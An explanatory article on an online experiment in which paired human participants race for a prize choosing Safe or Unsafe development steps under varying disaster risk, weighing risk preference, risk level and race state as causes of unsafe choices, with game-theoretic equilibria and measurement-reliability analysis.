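# What drives unsafe choices in experimental AI races: risk preference, level of risk, or the state of the race

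## The race between speed and safety, and three explanations for unsafe choices

In a technological race, several developers work towards the same technology, and the first to finish takes most of the reward. Testing and review take time, so a developer who skips them moves faster but accepts a larger chance that the product will fail or do harm. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and work on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) has added the danger of the product to those models. More recently, researchers have run such races in the laboratory, paying people to compete and recording when each takes the faster, riskier option.

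Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of home battery, and a large buyer will sign with whichever finishes first. Each month, each firm can run a full set of fire tests or skip them and start early on the next stage. A firm that skips the tests once will probably avoid a recall, but one that skips them every month may win the contract and then lose all it has earned in a recall. If one firm skips its tests after several careful months, its managers may like to gamble, they may think the danger is small enough to accept, or they may be reacting to the other firm, which has just skipped its own tests or pulled ahead.

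Laboratory versions of the race reduce the monthly decision to a choice between two options, which Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) call Safe and Unsafe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They ask which of the three explanations best fits what people do.

### Where the worry comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that appeared as a journal article in 2016, gave an early formal model of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s*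 and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team settles at a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is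 50%. With five teams it is 80%. None of the teams is reckless, and all have the same goals and attitude to risk, so the danger comes from the incentive to finish first.

The result changes when all teams can see each other's capabilities. It then depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below the leader's level minus Δ, and it will do so only if that leaves it better off than letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, or total safety if the gap exceeds *e*. This means a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, which is why Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

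The model gives the equilibrium directly. The report only sketches how teams would reach it, with each team repeatedly cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The algebra cannot show whether people behave this way.

Talk of an AI race may itself cause harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) considered the risks of both an actual race and the race narrative, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. People respond to the race they believe they are in, and that belief can be wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that it is wrong in the case of the United States and China. It notes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence,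 the supposed finishing line. It also warns that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling.

Developers now voice the worry too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) doubted that the race and the push for safety could be reconciled at all. That may be too bleak, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage it.

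### Three explanations and what each predicts

*Risk preference* is a person's general willingness to accept a gamble, and an experimenter can measure it before the race by offering a paid choice among lotteries. If it drives unsafe choices, bold people should choose Unsafe and cautious people should choose Safe in any race, whoever is ahead and whatever the rival has just done. In the battery example, the board that wants more fire tests should then hire more cautious managers.

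The second explanation is that unsafe choices depend on the *level of danger*. When an accident is more likely or more damaging, bold and cautious people alike should choose Unsafe less often. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common hazard of disaster. Perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high. A *private risk* harms only the player who created it, while a *shared risk*, like the hazard in that model, also harms others. Someone who cares only about their own earnings has reason to count all of a private risk but only their own portion of a shared one, so a given danger should deter them less when much of the harm falls on other people.

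The third explanation is that choices depend on the *race state*, which is everything the players know about the race when they choose, including the actions so far and the gap between the players. A choice can therefore change even if the person and the danger stay the same. For example, the same manager, facing the same fire risk, might run the tests in March but skip them in April because of something that happened in the race in between.

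The firm could be reacting to its rival's last action or to its own place in the race. *Reciprocity* means answering the rival's last action with the same action. *Race position* is the part of the race state that covers which firm is ahead and by how many steps. A rival that makes an unsafe move has skipped its tests and usually gained ground by doing so, so after a single such month no observer could tell which of the two the first firm was reacting to.

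In longer races, reciprocity and concern for position can predict different choices. If a firm is well ahead and its rival has just skipped its tests, a manager who reciprocates will skip them too, whereas one who cares about position has a lead to protect and room to be careful. If the firm is well behind and its rival has just run its tests in full, a manager who reciprocates will choose Safe, whereas one anxious to catch up will choose Unsafe. Reciprocity can lead firms to copy caution as well as carelessness, so a single developer that visibly slows down might prompt another to do the same. If position is what matters to managers, slowing down could fail to have that effect, because a firm that is still behind may treat its rival's pause as a chance to catch up.

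There is also more than one explanation based on position in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts corners when the second team is close. Another idea is that the team behind cuts corners because it has little to lose and ground to make up. The gap between teams matters in both explanations, but they differ on who will take the risk and when.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A bold person may be quicker to choose Unsafe after another player does, and a cautious person may respond that way only while the danger is low. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the behaviour each explanation accounts for.

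### What an experiment adds

Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and different assumptions can lead to opposite advice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Both results can be correct under their own assumptions, but they are not evidence about what people do.

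Case histories concern real people with real stakes, but their possible causes are hard to separate. A company that cuts corners may have a bold founder, a belief that the danger is low and a rival close behind, and bold founders may be more likely to enter races. Testimony from insiders has the same weakness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other AI companies adopt a safety practice after job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. That may well happen, but Amodei is an interested party, and nobody knows what the other companies would have done otherwise.

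A laboratory experiment can separate the three explanations. The experimenter pays people according to how they play, so a risky choice that goes wrong reduces their earnings, unlike an answer to a questionnaire. The experimenter also sets the rules, and so knows exactly how dangerous each option is and how far apart the players are. Finally, the experimenter can randomly assign people to different versions of the game, called *treatments*, which differ in one feature that the experimenter has deliberately changed, such as the chance of an accident. Random assignment spreads bold and cautious people about evenly across the treatments, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the changed feature.

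The third explanation, the state of the race, is harder to test through random assignment. An experimenter can randomly assign the level of risk, but when two players choose freely, the gap between them and the rival's last move depend on their own choices. A correlation between either of these and a later Unsafe choice is therefore weaker evidence of cause than a difference between randomly assigned treatments.

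How much to trust a result also depends on when the researchers decided to look for it. They fix a *preregistered* test, usually in a public document, before collecting the data, and choose an *exploratory* test afterwards. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so someone who makes twenty comparisons where no real effect exists should expect about one "significant" finding. Exploratory results can be true and important, but they need a new experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their tests of danger and risk preference, but took up most of the race-state questions only after seeing the data.

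Because each choice is either Safe or Unsafe, researchers usually analyse choices with a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). Each circumstance has a *log-odds coefficient*, and the exponential of that coefficient is the number by which the odds are multiplied. Suppose the coefficient for "the rival chose Unsafe last round" is 0.6. The exponential of 0.6 is about 1.82, so for a person who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 1.82 to 1, or a chance of about 65%. For a person who starts at 20%, the same coefficient raises the chance to only about 31%. A coefficient of zero means no change, and a negative one means that Unsafe becomes less likely.

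Direct evidence of this kind is recent and scarce. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the experiment, began in May 2023 on the premise that earlier work was mostly theoretical and that nobody had yet used paid behavioural experiments to study AI risks. Its race experiment came out in July 2026. A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models through the same kind of race. Other evidence is older and less direct. It comes from economists' experiments on patent races, which bear on how leaders and laggards behave, and on tournaments, where people compete for a prize by rank and sometimes gamble to get it. Those studies rarely include the shortcut that makes the battery firms' problem hard, which speeds up the race but adds to a danger the winner may face at the end.

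## The two-player AI race experiment: rules, sample and incentives

The race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is based on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, developers share the income from a market in every round and compete for a much larger prize at the end. A developer who takes precautions pays a cost and moves at normal speed. One who skips them pays nothing and moves one and a half times as fast, but may suffer a setback and lose everything. In the experiment, pairs of strangers play online for money under broadly the same rules.

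The wider project at Teesside University also proposed to test sanctions for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. The two-player race has none of these and no regulator, and its players always have an incentive to go faster.

### Rules and payment

Participants read that they each represent a company in a "technological race" against another participant's company. Whoever has made the most development steps at the end achieves "technological supremacy". The instructions do not mention AI, but they label the two options SAFE and UNSAFE, so participants can see which one is careless.

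In each round, both players choose at the same time and learn the other's choice only afterwards. Safe advances a company by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earns something at once, in experimental units worth 2 pence each. A player's earnings for the round depend on both choices:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

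The four numbers follow from the theoretical model. The market is worth 4 units a round, the companies divide it in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 unit for precautions. Two Safe companies receive 2 units each and keep 1. If only one company chooses Unsafe, it moves at speed 1.5 and its rival at speed 1, so it receives three fifths of the market, or 2.4 units, while the rival receives 1.6 and keeps 0.6. Two Unsafe companies receive 2 units each and keep all of it.

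After each round, a results screen shows both players' choices, what each earned and how far each advanced. When they choose again, players can see both companies' last actions, along with accumulated earnings, setback risk and progress, so they don't have to remember or guess the state of the race.

Every race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, a virtual die roll gives the race a 20% chance of ending. The expected length is nine rounds, although five is the most likely length and about a third of races should last ten or more. The instructions gave the average as ten because of an arithmetic error, which the researchers noticed only when they analysed the data. The 173 races averaged 9.56 rounds.

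Economists use random endings because players behave differently in a known last round, when they have no future cooperation to protect and no retaliation to fear. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared four ways of running long games and found that people behaved as if future rounds mattered only when the method included a random ending. One of those methods, like the race, began with a fixed number of rounds. The fixed rounds still give players some useful information, since they know that none of the first four can be the last.

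When the race ends, the company with more steps receives a prize of 100 units, or each company receives 50 if they tie. The winner, or each tied player, then faces a setback with this probability:

*setback risk = maximum risk × (rounds played Unsafe ÷ all rounds played)*

The instructions for the three treatments differ only in the maximum risk, which is 10%, 60% or 90%. If a player in the 60% treatment wins a nine-round race after choosing Unsafe in three rounds, the chance of a setback is a third of 60%, or 20%. In a setback, the player loses the prize and everything they earned from the rounds.

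A player who finishes behind receives no prize but keeps the round earnings and faces no setback, however often they chose Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* treats this asymmetry as what makes Unsafe development a gamble rather than a risk-free way to move faster. The asymmetry also makes losing safe, which matters a good deal when the maximum risk is 90%.

The prize is worth £2, while a single round pays between 1.2p and 4.8p. Participants also receive a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work, and their bonus from all tasks is capped at £5. A player who suffers a setback loses only what they earned in the race, though the wording in the instructions ("you lose all your earnings") could suggest a larger loss. The sums are small but not trivial compared with the fixed fee, and most of the bonus depends on the race.

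A session opens with the paid choice among lotteries that measures risk preference. Participants do not learn the result of their lottery until the end, so it cannot affect how they play the race. They then read four pages of instructions and have five attempts at a comprehension test. The experiment runs on oTree, a platform for online experiments, and allows up to 15 minutes to find each person a competitor and two minutes for each decision. If one player drops out, the race stops and the other keeps what they have earned so far. After the race, participants explain in their own words why they chose Safe or Unsafe and whether the rival's choices affected theirs.

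### The sample and the preregistered plan

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment.

| Maximum risk | Data collection | Recruited | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | June to July 2024 | 128 | 104 |
| 90% | August to October 2024 | 196 | 139 |
| 10% | November 2024 to July 2025 | 147 | 97 |

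Most of the 131 people who did not finish were lost from the study before the race. Of the 131, 87 ran out of time at a stage other than the race, 27 failed the comprehension test five times, four left before the lottery task and three waited too long for a competitor. The other ten were in five pairs in which one player timed out during the race. Because so few races were cut short, losing players are unlikely to have quit often enough to distort the results.

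The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. They exclude the first round because there is no previous action to respond to. Other analyses of the same data have slightly different totals. For example, *Humans Are More Diverse* includes 341 people in some of its comparisons, one of whom has an incomplete record.

The 338 participants include equal numbers of men and women, with an average age of 28.5. South Africans make up 44% and Poles 11%, but the mix varies between treatments. In the 10% treatment, 67 of the 97 people are South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% treatment. The treatments ran one after another, so the treatment a person joined depended on when they signed up, which may partly explain the difference. The regressions adjust for nationality, but comparisons between treatments are still less reliable than if the researchers had randomly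 assigned people to all three over the same period.

The researchers registered their plan on 24 May 2024, a month before they collected data. It covered only the 60% and 90% treatments, which they labelled low and high risk. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that risk preference would influence Unsafe choices in both treatments, and more strongly at 90%. The plan also included an exploratory question about which strategies people use and whether these change with the risk.

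The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Many participants had chosen Unsafe in the first round and then responded to what their rival did, which the original model had not predicted. A revised model predicted clearer differences at a lower level of risk, so they collected new data to test it. Because they had already seen the 60% and 90% data when they made this prediction, comparing the 10% treatment with either of the others is less protected against hindsight than comparing 60% with 90%.

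### What the payoffs reward

In any single round, Unsafe pays 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the rival does, and moves the company further. Both companies also earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, receiving 2 units each instead of 1. Game theorists call a game with these round payoffs *Deadlock*. Private and common interest don't conflict in it, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects. If the race consisted only of round payoffs, there would be no reason to choose Safe.

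The prize and the setback change that. Take a race of the expected length, nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe earn 9 units each from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, which makes 59. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 68, but each then faces the maximum risk of losing it all. Their average earnings are:

*68 × (1 − maximum risk)*

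This comes to 61.2 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Mutual Safe becomes the better outcome once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, where the formula gives 59. In the 60% and 90% treatments, two players who choose Unsafe do much worse than two who choose Safe. In the 10% treatment they do slightly better, and since they can't harm anyone outside the pair, it is hard to call their behaviour a failure of safety in any sense that matters beyond the game.

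The threshold is higher in the original theory. Han and colleagues found that, when the prize is large and close, mutual safety is better for the developers only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer. For *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 33%. In their model, a race ends when somebody completes a fixed number of steps, so two fast developers reach the prize sooner than two slow ones. In the experiment, a random draw ends the race regardless of progress, so extra steps help a player only if the rival does not take them too. If both players speed up, they tie, just as they would if both went slowly.

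Every player advances at least 1 step per round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who chooses Unsafe more often always wins. The gap between the two players, in steps, is half the difference in their numbers of Unsafe choices. A single Unsafe choice is therefore enough to beat a rival who makes none, and the prize is 100 units regardless of the size of the lead.

Suppose the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds earns 8 units from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and 100 from the prize, a total of 110.4. The setback risk is one ninth of the maximum. Average earnings for different numbers of Unsafe choices, in units, are as follows:

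| Unsafe choices in nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 3 | 109 | 91 | 79 |
| 5 | 110 | 77 | 58 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

The first Unsafe choice is clearly worth making in every treatment, because it turns half a prize into a whole one for a small risk. Each additional Unsafe choice earns another 1.4 units and adds a ninth of the maximum risk. When the maximum risk is 90%, each one adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing over 100 units, which far outweighs the extra earnings. When it is 10%, the expected loss from the added risk is about equal to the extra earnings, so a player who cares only about average earnings has almost no reason to prefer one Unsafe choice to nine. The actual length of the race varies, but allowing for this lowers the figures for a single Unsafe choice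 by at most two units.

An early lead also becomes less risky over time, because the setback risk depends on the share of rounds played Unsafe, and later Safe choices lower that share. A player in the 60% treatment who chooses Unsafe only in the first round has a setback risk of 60% after one round, 12% after five and under 7% after nine. If the rival always chooses Safe, the player stays half a step ahead throughout.

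If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the player cannot get ahead and can only decide whether to keep up. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds produces a tie and average earnings of about 61, 27 or 6.8 units, depending on the treatment. A player who chooses Safe once finishes half a step behind and earns only 16.6 units, 0.6 from that round and 16 from the others, but faces no setback. Always choosing Safe earns even less, at 5.4 units.

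When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players earn more on average by keeping up with their opponent. At 90%, a narrow loss is worth more than a tie (16.6 units against 6.8). The switch occurs at a maximum risk of about 76%. In the 90% treatment, the winner of a narrow race holds 118.4 units but has a 90% chance of losing them, which leaves an average of 11.8. This is less than the loser's 16.6, so a player who understands the incentives may prefer to finish second.

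These figures are averages, so they describe the choices of a player who is indifferent to risk. A player who dislikes gambles would put a lower value on a prize that might vanish, and one who enjoys them would put a higher value on it. The averages also assume that the rival sticks to one action throughout, whereas most of the difficulty of the real game comes from rivals who react.

### Four simple strategies and their equilibria

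To study rivals who react, Fernández Domingos and Han reduced the many possible strategies to four. *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* ignore what the rival does. *Conditionally Safe* begins with Safe and then copies the rival's previous action. *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* begins with Unsafe and then copies in the same way. *Humans Are More Diverse* labels this last strategy *Conditional Unsafe*.

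Han and colleagues had included the first three strategies in their model, reasoning that a careful developer who sees a rival cutting corners might start doing the same to avoid further disadvantage. The fourth strategy allows for people who start aggressively but are willing to calm down if the rival does. Both copying strategies are versions of Tit-for-Tat, a well-known strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They are purely reciprocal and do not depend on who is ahead.

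When two players must each commit to Always Safe or Always Unsafe, the stable outcomes, in which neither would want to switch, depend on the maximum risk. Below about 51%, the only stable outcome is for both to choose Always Unsafe. Above about 92%, it is for both to choose Always Safe. Between these levels, both outcomes are stable, and each player should make the choice they expect the other to make. The 60% and 90% treatments fall in this range, so two players in the same treatment could sensibly make opposite choices because they had different expectations of their rivals.

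Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels of risk, because one of the two copying strategies beats it. The copier that opens with Unsafe goes half a step ahead in the first round, then copies Safe for the rest of the race. It wins with very little risk and earns 109, 103 or 99 units in the three treatments, compared with 59 for a tie.

At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe in every round. Each player may be following Always Unsafe or the copier strategy that opens with Unsafe. An observer couldn't tell which from their choices, because both strategies open with Unsafe and the copier then repeats its opponent's Unsafe choices.

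At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. Two such players choose Safe throughout and earn 59 units each. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards, finishing half a step behind. This narrow loss is worth 16.6 units, more than the player would earn by always choosing Unsafe too, so mutual Unsafe play is no longer stable.

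Two Conditionally Safe players are not stable at a maximum risk of 60%, because either can earn slightly more by switching to the copier that opens with Unsafe. The switcher then starts with Unsafe and the other player with Safe, and since each copies the other's last action, they swap actions every round. The switcher finishes half a step ahead and wins if the race lasts an odd number of rounds, and the two tie if it lasts an even number. Over all possible race lengths, switching earns about 62 units at 60%, compared with 59 from staying Safe. At 90% it earns only about 47. The 60% treatment lies just below the level of risk at which the prediction changes.

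| Maximum risk | Equilibrium strategies | What happens in the race | Average earnings of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe or the copier that opens with Unsafe | Both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 |
| 60% | Always Unsafe or the copier that opens with Unsafe | Both always choose Unsafe | 27.2 |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | Both always choose Safe | 59 |

Players who follow these equilibria earn the least at the middle level of risk. At 60%, the risk destroys more than half their earnings but is too small to make either of them play safe. At 90%, it deters both, and they earn more than twice as much as at 60%. Han and colleagues found a similar middle zone in their theory, between risks of about 33% and 78%, where developers would be better off if all were safe but the unsafe habits of successful developers spread through the population.

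These equilibria hold only when players are limited to the four strategies. Real players can choose from many more, including some that exploit the rule about when a race can end. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a player facing a Conditionally Safe rival chooses Unsafe only in the fifth round. One race in five ends before the rival can respond, and the player wins the whole prize. In the other races, the rival copies the Unsafe choice in the sixth round and they finish level. This plan earns about 61 units on average, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe. Fully rational players might therefore not remain Safe even at 90%, and an Unsafe choice in that treatment need not come from a mistake or a preference for risk.

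## Personal attitude to risk as the explanation

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that individual rates of Unsafe play in the race experiment covered almost the whole range from never to always at each level of maximum risk, even though everyone in a treatment faced the same payoffs. An obvious explanation is that some people are more willing to gamble than others.

### Why risk preference should matter

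The best evidence for this explanation comes from research on who chooses to compete. Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, asked 360 students in Bonn to multiply numbers for ten minutes. Before starting, the students chose between a fixed payment of 400 points and pay that depended on results. Depending on the treatment, the second option was ten points per correct answer, half the revenue of a two-person team, or a tournament that paid 1,300 points to the better of two students and nothing to the other.

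The students also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Among equally productive students, each additional point on this scale raised the chance of choosing payment per answer by 5.3 percentage points and the chance of entering the tournament by 8.7. On these figures, a student who answered 8 would be roughly 40 percentage points more likely to enter the tournament than one who answered 3. Risk attitude had no clear effect on whether students chose team pay.

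The students rated themselves at the end of the session, after learning what they had earned from the task, so winning or losing may have affected some of their answers. However, Dohmen and Falk found much the same pattern in a large, representative survey of German adults, in which risk-tolerant workers were more likely to have jobs with performance pay. They also cite a field experiment with 450 people, in which answers to the same question predicted risky choices for real money.

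Stated attitudes to risk are also related to behaviour outside the laboratory. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin who were given 39 measures of risk-taking. The researchers extracted a general tendency from people's descriptions of themselves and found that it extended to real activities such as smoking. The link may be weaker than this suggests, since a 2026 paper is titled *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*.

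If personal attitude to risk drove unsafe choices in a race, the people in charge of a laboratory would matter more than the race itself. A large prize would attract bold people, who would cut more corners than the average person.

### The Eckel–Grossman task

To measure risk preference, Fernández Domingos and Han used a task developed by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. Each participant chose one of six gambles, and a virtual coin flip then decided which of two amounts they received, in the same units as the race:

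| Gamble | Lower amount | Higher amount | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 70 | 36 | 34 |

The standard deviation measures how far the two amounts lie from their average. Gamble 1 pays 28 units (56p) for certain. Each of the next four gambles adds 2 units to the average and 6 to the standard deviation, so a person who moves down the list accepts more risk for higher average earnings. Gamble 6 is riskier than Gamble 5 but has the same average. Someone who cares only about average earnings would be indifferent between the two, and only someone who enjoys risk has a reason to prefer Gamble 6.

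Each choice is consistent with a range of attitudes to risk. For example, someone who gets the same extra satisfaction from every doubling of their money should choose the gamble whose two equally likely amounts have the largest product. This is Gamble 3, where 20 × 44 = 880, compared with 864 for Gamble 2 and 832 for Gamble 4. Someone slightly bolder or slightly more cautious would also choose Gamble 3, so the task does not separate these people.

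Fernández Domingos and Han scored the gambles from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.17, close to the score for Gamble 3. Gamble 3 was the most common choice in the 60% and 90% treatments, but in the 10% treatment the most common choice was the certain payment.

### Lottery choices and Unsafe play

The data supported none of the three registered predictions about risk preference. In the preregistered regression, people who took riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant (log-odds coefficient of −0.045 per step towards a riskier gamble, p = 0.15). The estimated effect was more negative when the maximum risk was higher, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.17).

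The six main regressions gave smaller coefficients, between −0.012 and −0.027. Most of them control for what players did in earlier rounds, which could hide a real effect. For example, if bold people tend to open with Unsafe, comparing only people who made the same opening move would remove part of the effect of boldness. The simplest regression adjusts only for treatment, age, sex and nationality, so it avoids this problem. Its coefficient is −0.012, with a standard error of 0.033.

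This effect is very small. On average, people chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. For someone who chose it at that rate, moving from the safest gamble to the riskiest would lower the figure to 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 65%.

*Humans Are More Diverse* compared each person's lottery choice with their overall rate of Unsafe play. The correlation among 341 people was −0.015 (p = 0.79), where 0 means no linear relationship. Average Unsafe play ranged from 49% to 62% across the six gamble choices. The most and least risk-tolerant groups differed by about five percentage points, well within what chance could produce. The analysis used the same participants, and Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors, so it confirms the arithmetic but is not a second experiment. The paper also gave language models risk personas, but these are instructions about how to behave,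 not measured preferences.

One association did survive, between players' lottery choices and their pattern of early play. An algorithm grouped players whose moves and positions in the first five rounds were similar, and the researchers compared the lottery choices of 286 people across these groups. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone by lottery choice and checks whether the average rank differs between groups by more than chance would produce (p = 0.001). Bold and cautious people may therefore follow different patterns that add up to the same amount of Unsafe play. One player might open with three Unsafe choices and then switch to Safe, while another begins with Safe and chooses Unsafe three times near the end.

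This result calls for caution because it is exploratory and the test does not adjust for treatment. Average gamble scores were 1.85 in the 10% treatment, 2.22 at 60% and 2.37 at 90%. If the level of danger also changed how people played, that alone could link lottery choices to patterns of play. The reported test statistic, 21.95, also matches p = 0.001 only if the test compared six or seven groups. The algorithm found eleven, which would give a p-value of about 0.015.

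### Noise in the measure

A null result means little if the measure is poor. One check is *retest reliability*, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives 0.8 as a conventional sign of good reliability, and 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures meant to capture the same thing.

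Tasks like the lottery choice tend to have low reliability as measures of risk preference and to correlate weakly with each other. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. They estimated an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural tasks, in which people choose between options, and 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. The average correlation between pairs of behavioural tasks was only 0.20.

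Results on the tasks in Frey and colleagues' study were even less correlated, averaging 0.08. When the researchers ranked people by boldness on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as with random ranks. The general tendency they found in self-descriptions was much more stable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a later study that drew on the same sample, puts its six-month reliability at 0.85.

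Dohmen and Falk's results on tournament entry rely on people's descriptions of themselves, whereas the race experiment used a single lottery choice and its closing questionnaire had no questions about attitudes to risk. The contrast is less clear-cut because Dohmen and Falk found that their students' self-ratings correlated strongly with choices among paid lotteries. Even so, the race experiment may have missed an effect of risk preference that a better measure would have found.

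Noise in measurements makes a correlation look weaker than it is, an effect called *attenuation*. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, used repeated paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology to replicate three classic experiments, and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for noise. Their method measures the same preference more than once and uses one measurement to help correct the error in another. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied it to risk preferences in a sample of 4,282 Dutch people and obtained stronger correlations. Fernández Domingos and Han could not apply this correction because each of their participants made only one lottery choice.

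It is still possible to work out how large an effect the noise could be hiding. The standard formula is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of lottery choice × reliability of Unsafe rate)*

With 341 people, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.09. Dividing both ends by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives the range of true correlations that remain possible. Nobody has measured either reliability in this experiment, so the values below are assumptions. For the lottery choice, 0.25 is Bagaïni and colleagues' average for behavioural tasks and 0.17 is the lower end of their interval. The other values are only illustrative.

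| Assumed reliability of lottery choice | Assumed reliability of Unsafe rate | Possible true correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 1 (no noise) | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.19 to 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| 0.17 | 0.5 | −0.42 to 0.31 |

If the reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.7, the true correlation could be as high as 0.22. At that upper limit, risk preference would explain about 5% of the variation in how often people choose Unsafe (0.22 squared), and a person whose taste for risk was one standard deviation above average would choose Unsafe about four percentage points more often. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions in the table, risk preference could explain only about 10% of the variation. A modest effect therefore remains possible, but noise alone seems unlikely to be hiding the main cause of unsafe choices. The correction also widens the range in both directions,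 and the best estimate stays close to zero.

The formula accounts only for noise, but a task can also measure the wrong thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well risk measures agreed. Much of the disagreement may arise because the measures capture different attitudes. If so, even a perfectly reliable lottery task might be a poor predictor of boldness in a race.

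Comparing men and women provides a rough check that does not depend on the lottery task. In Dohmen and Falk's experiment, men rated their willingness to take risks at 5.8 on average and women at 4.8, and other studies have found a similar difference. If risk preference drove unsafe choices, men should choose Unsafe more often. In the simplest regression, the coefficient for men is 0.110, with a standard error of 0.120. This is equivalent to a rise from 58% to 61% in the probability of choosing Unsafe, which could easily be due to chance. The result does not clearly support the explanation, though the check is weak because men's and women's attitudes to risk overlap a great deal.

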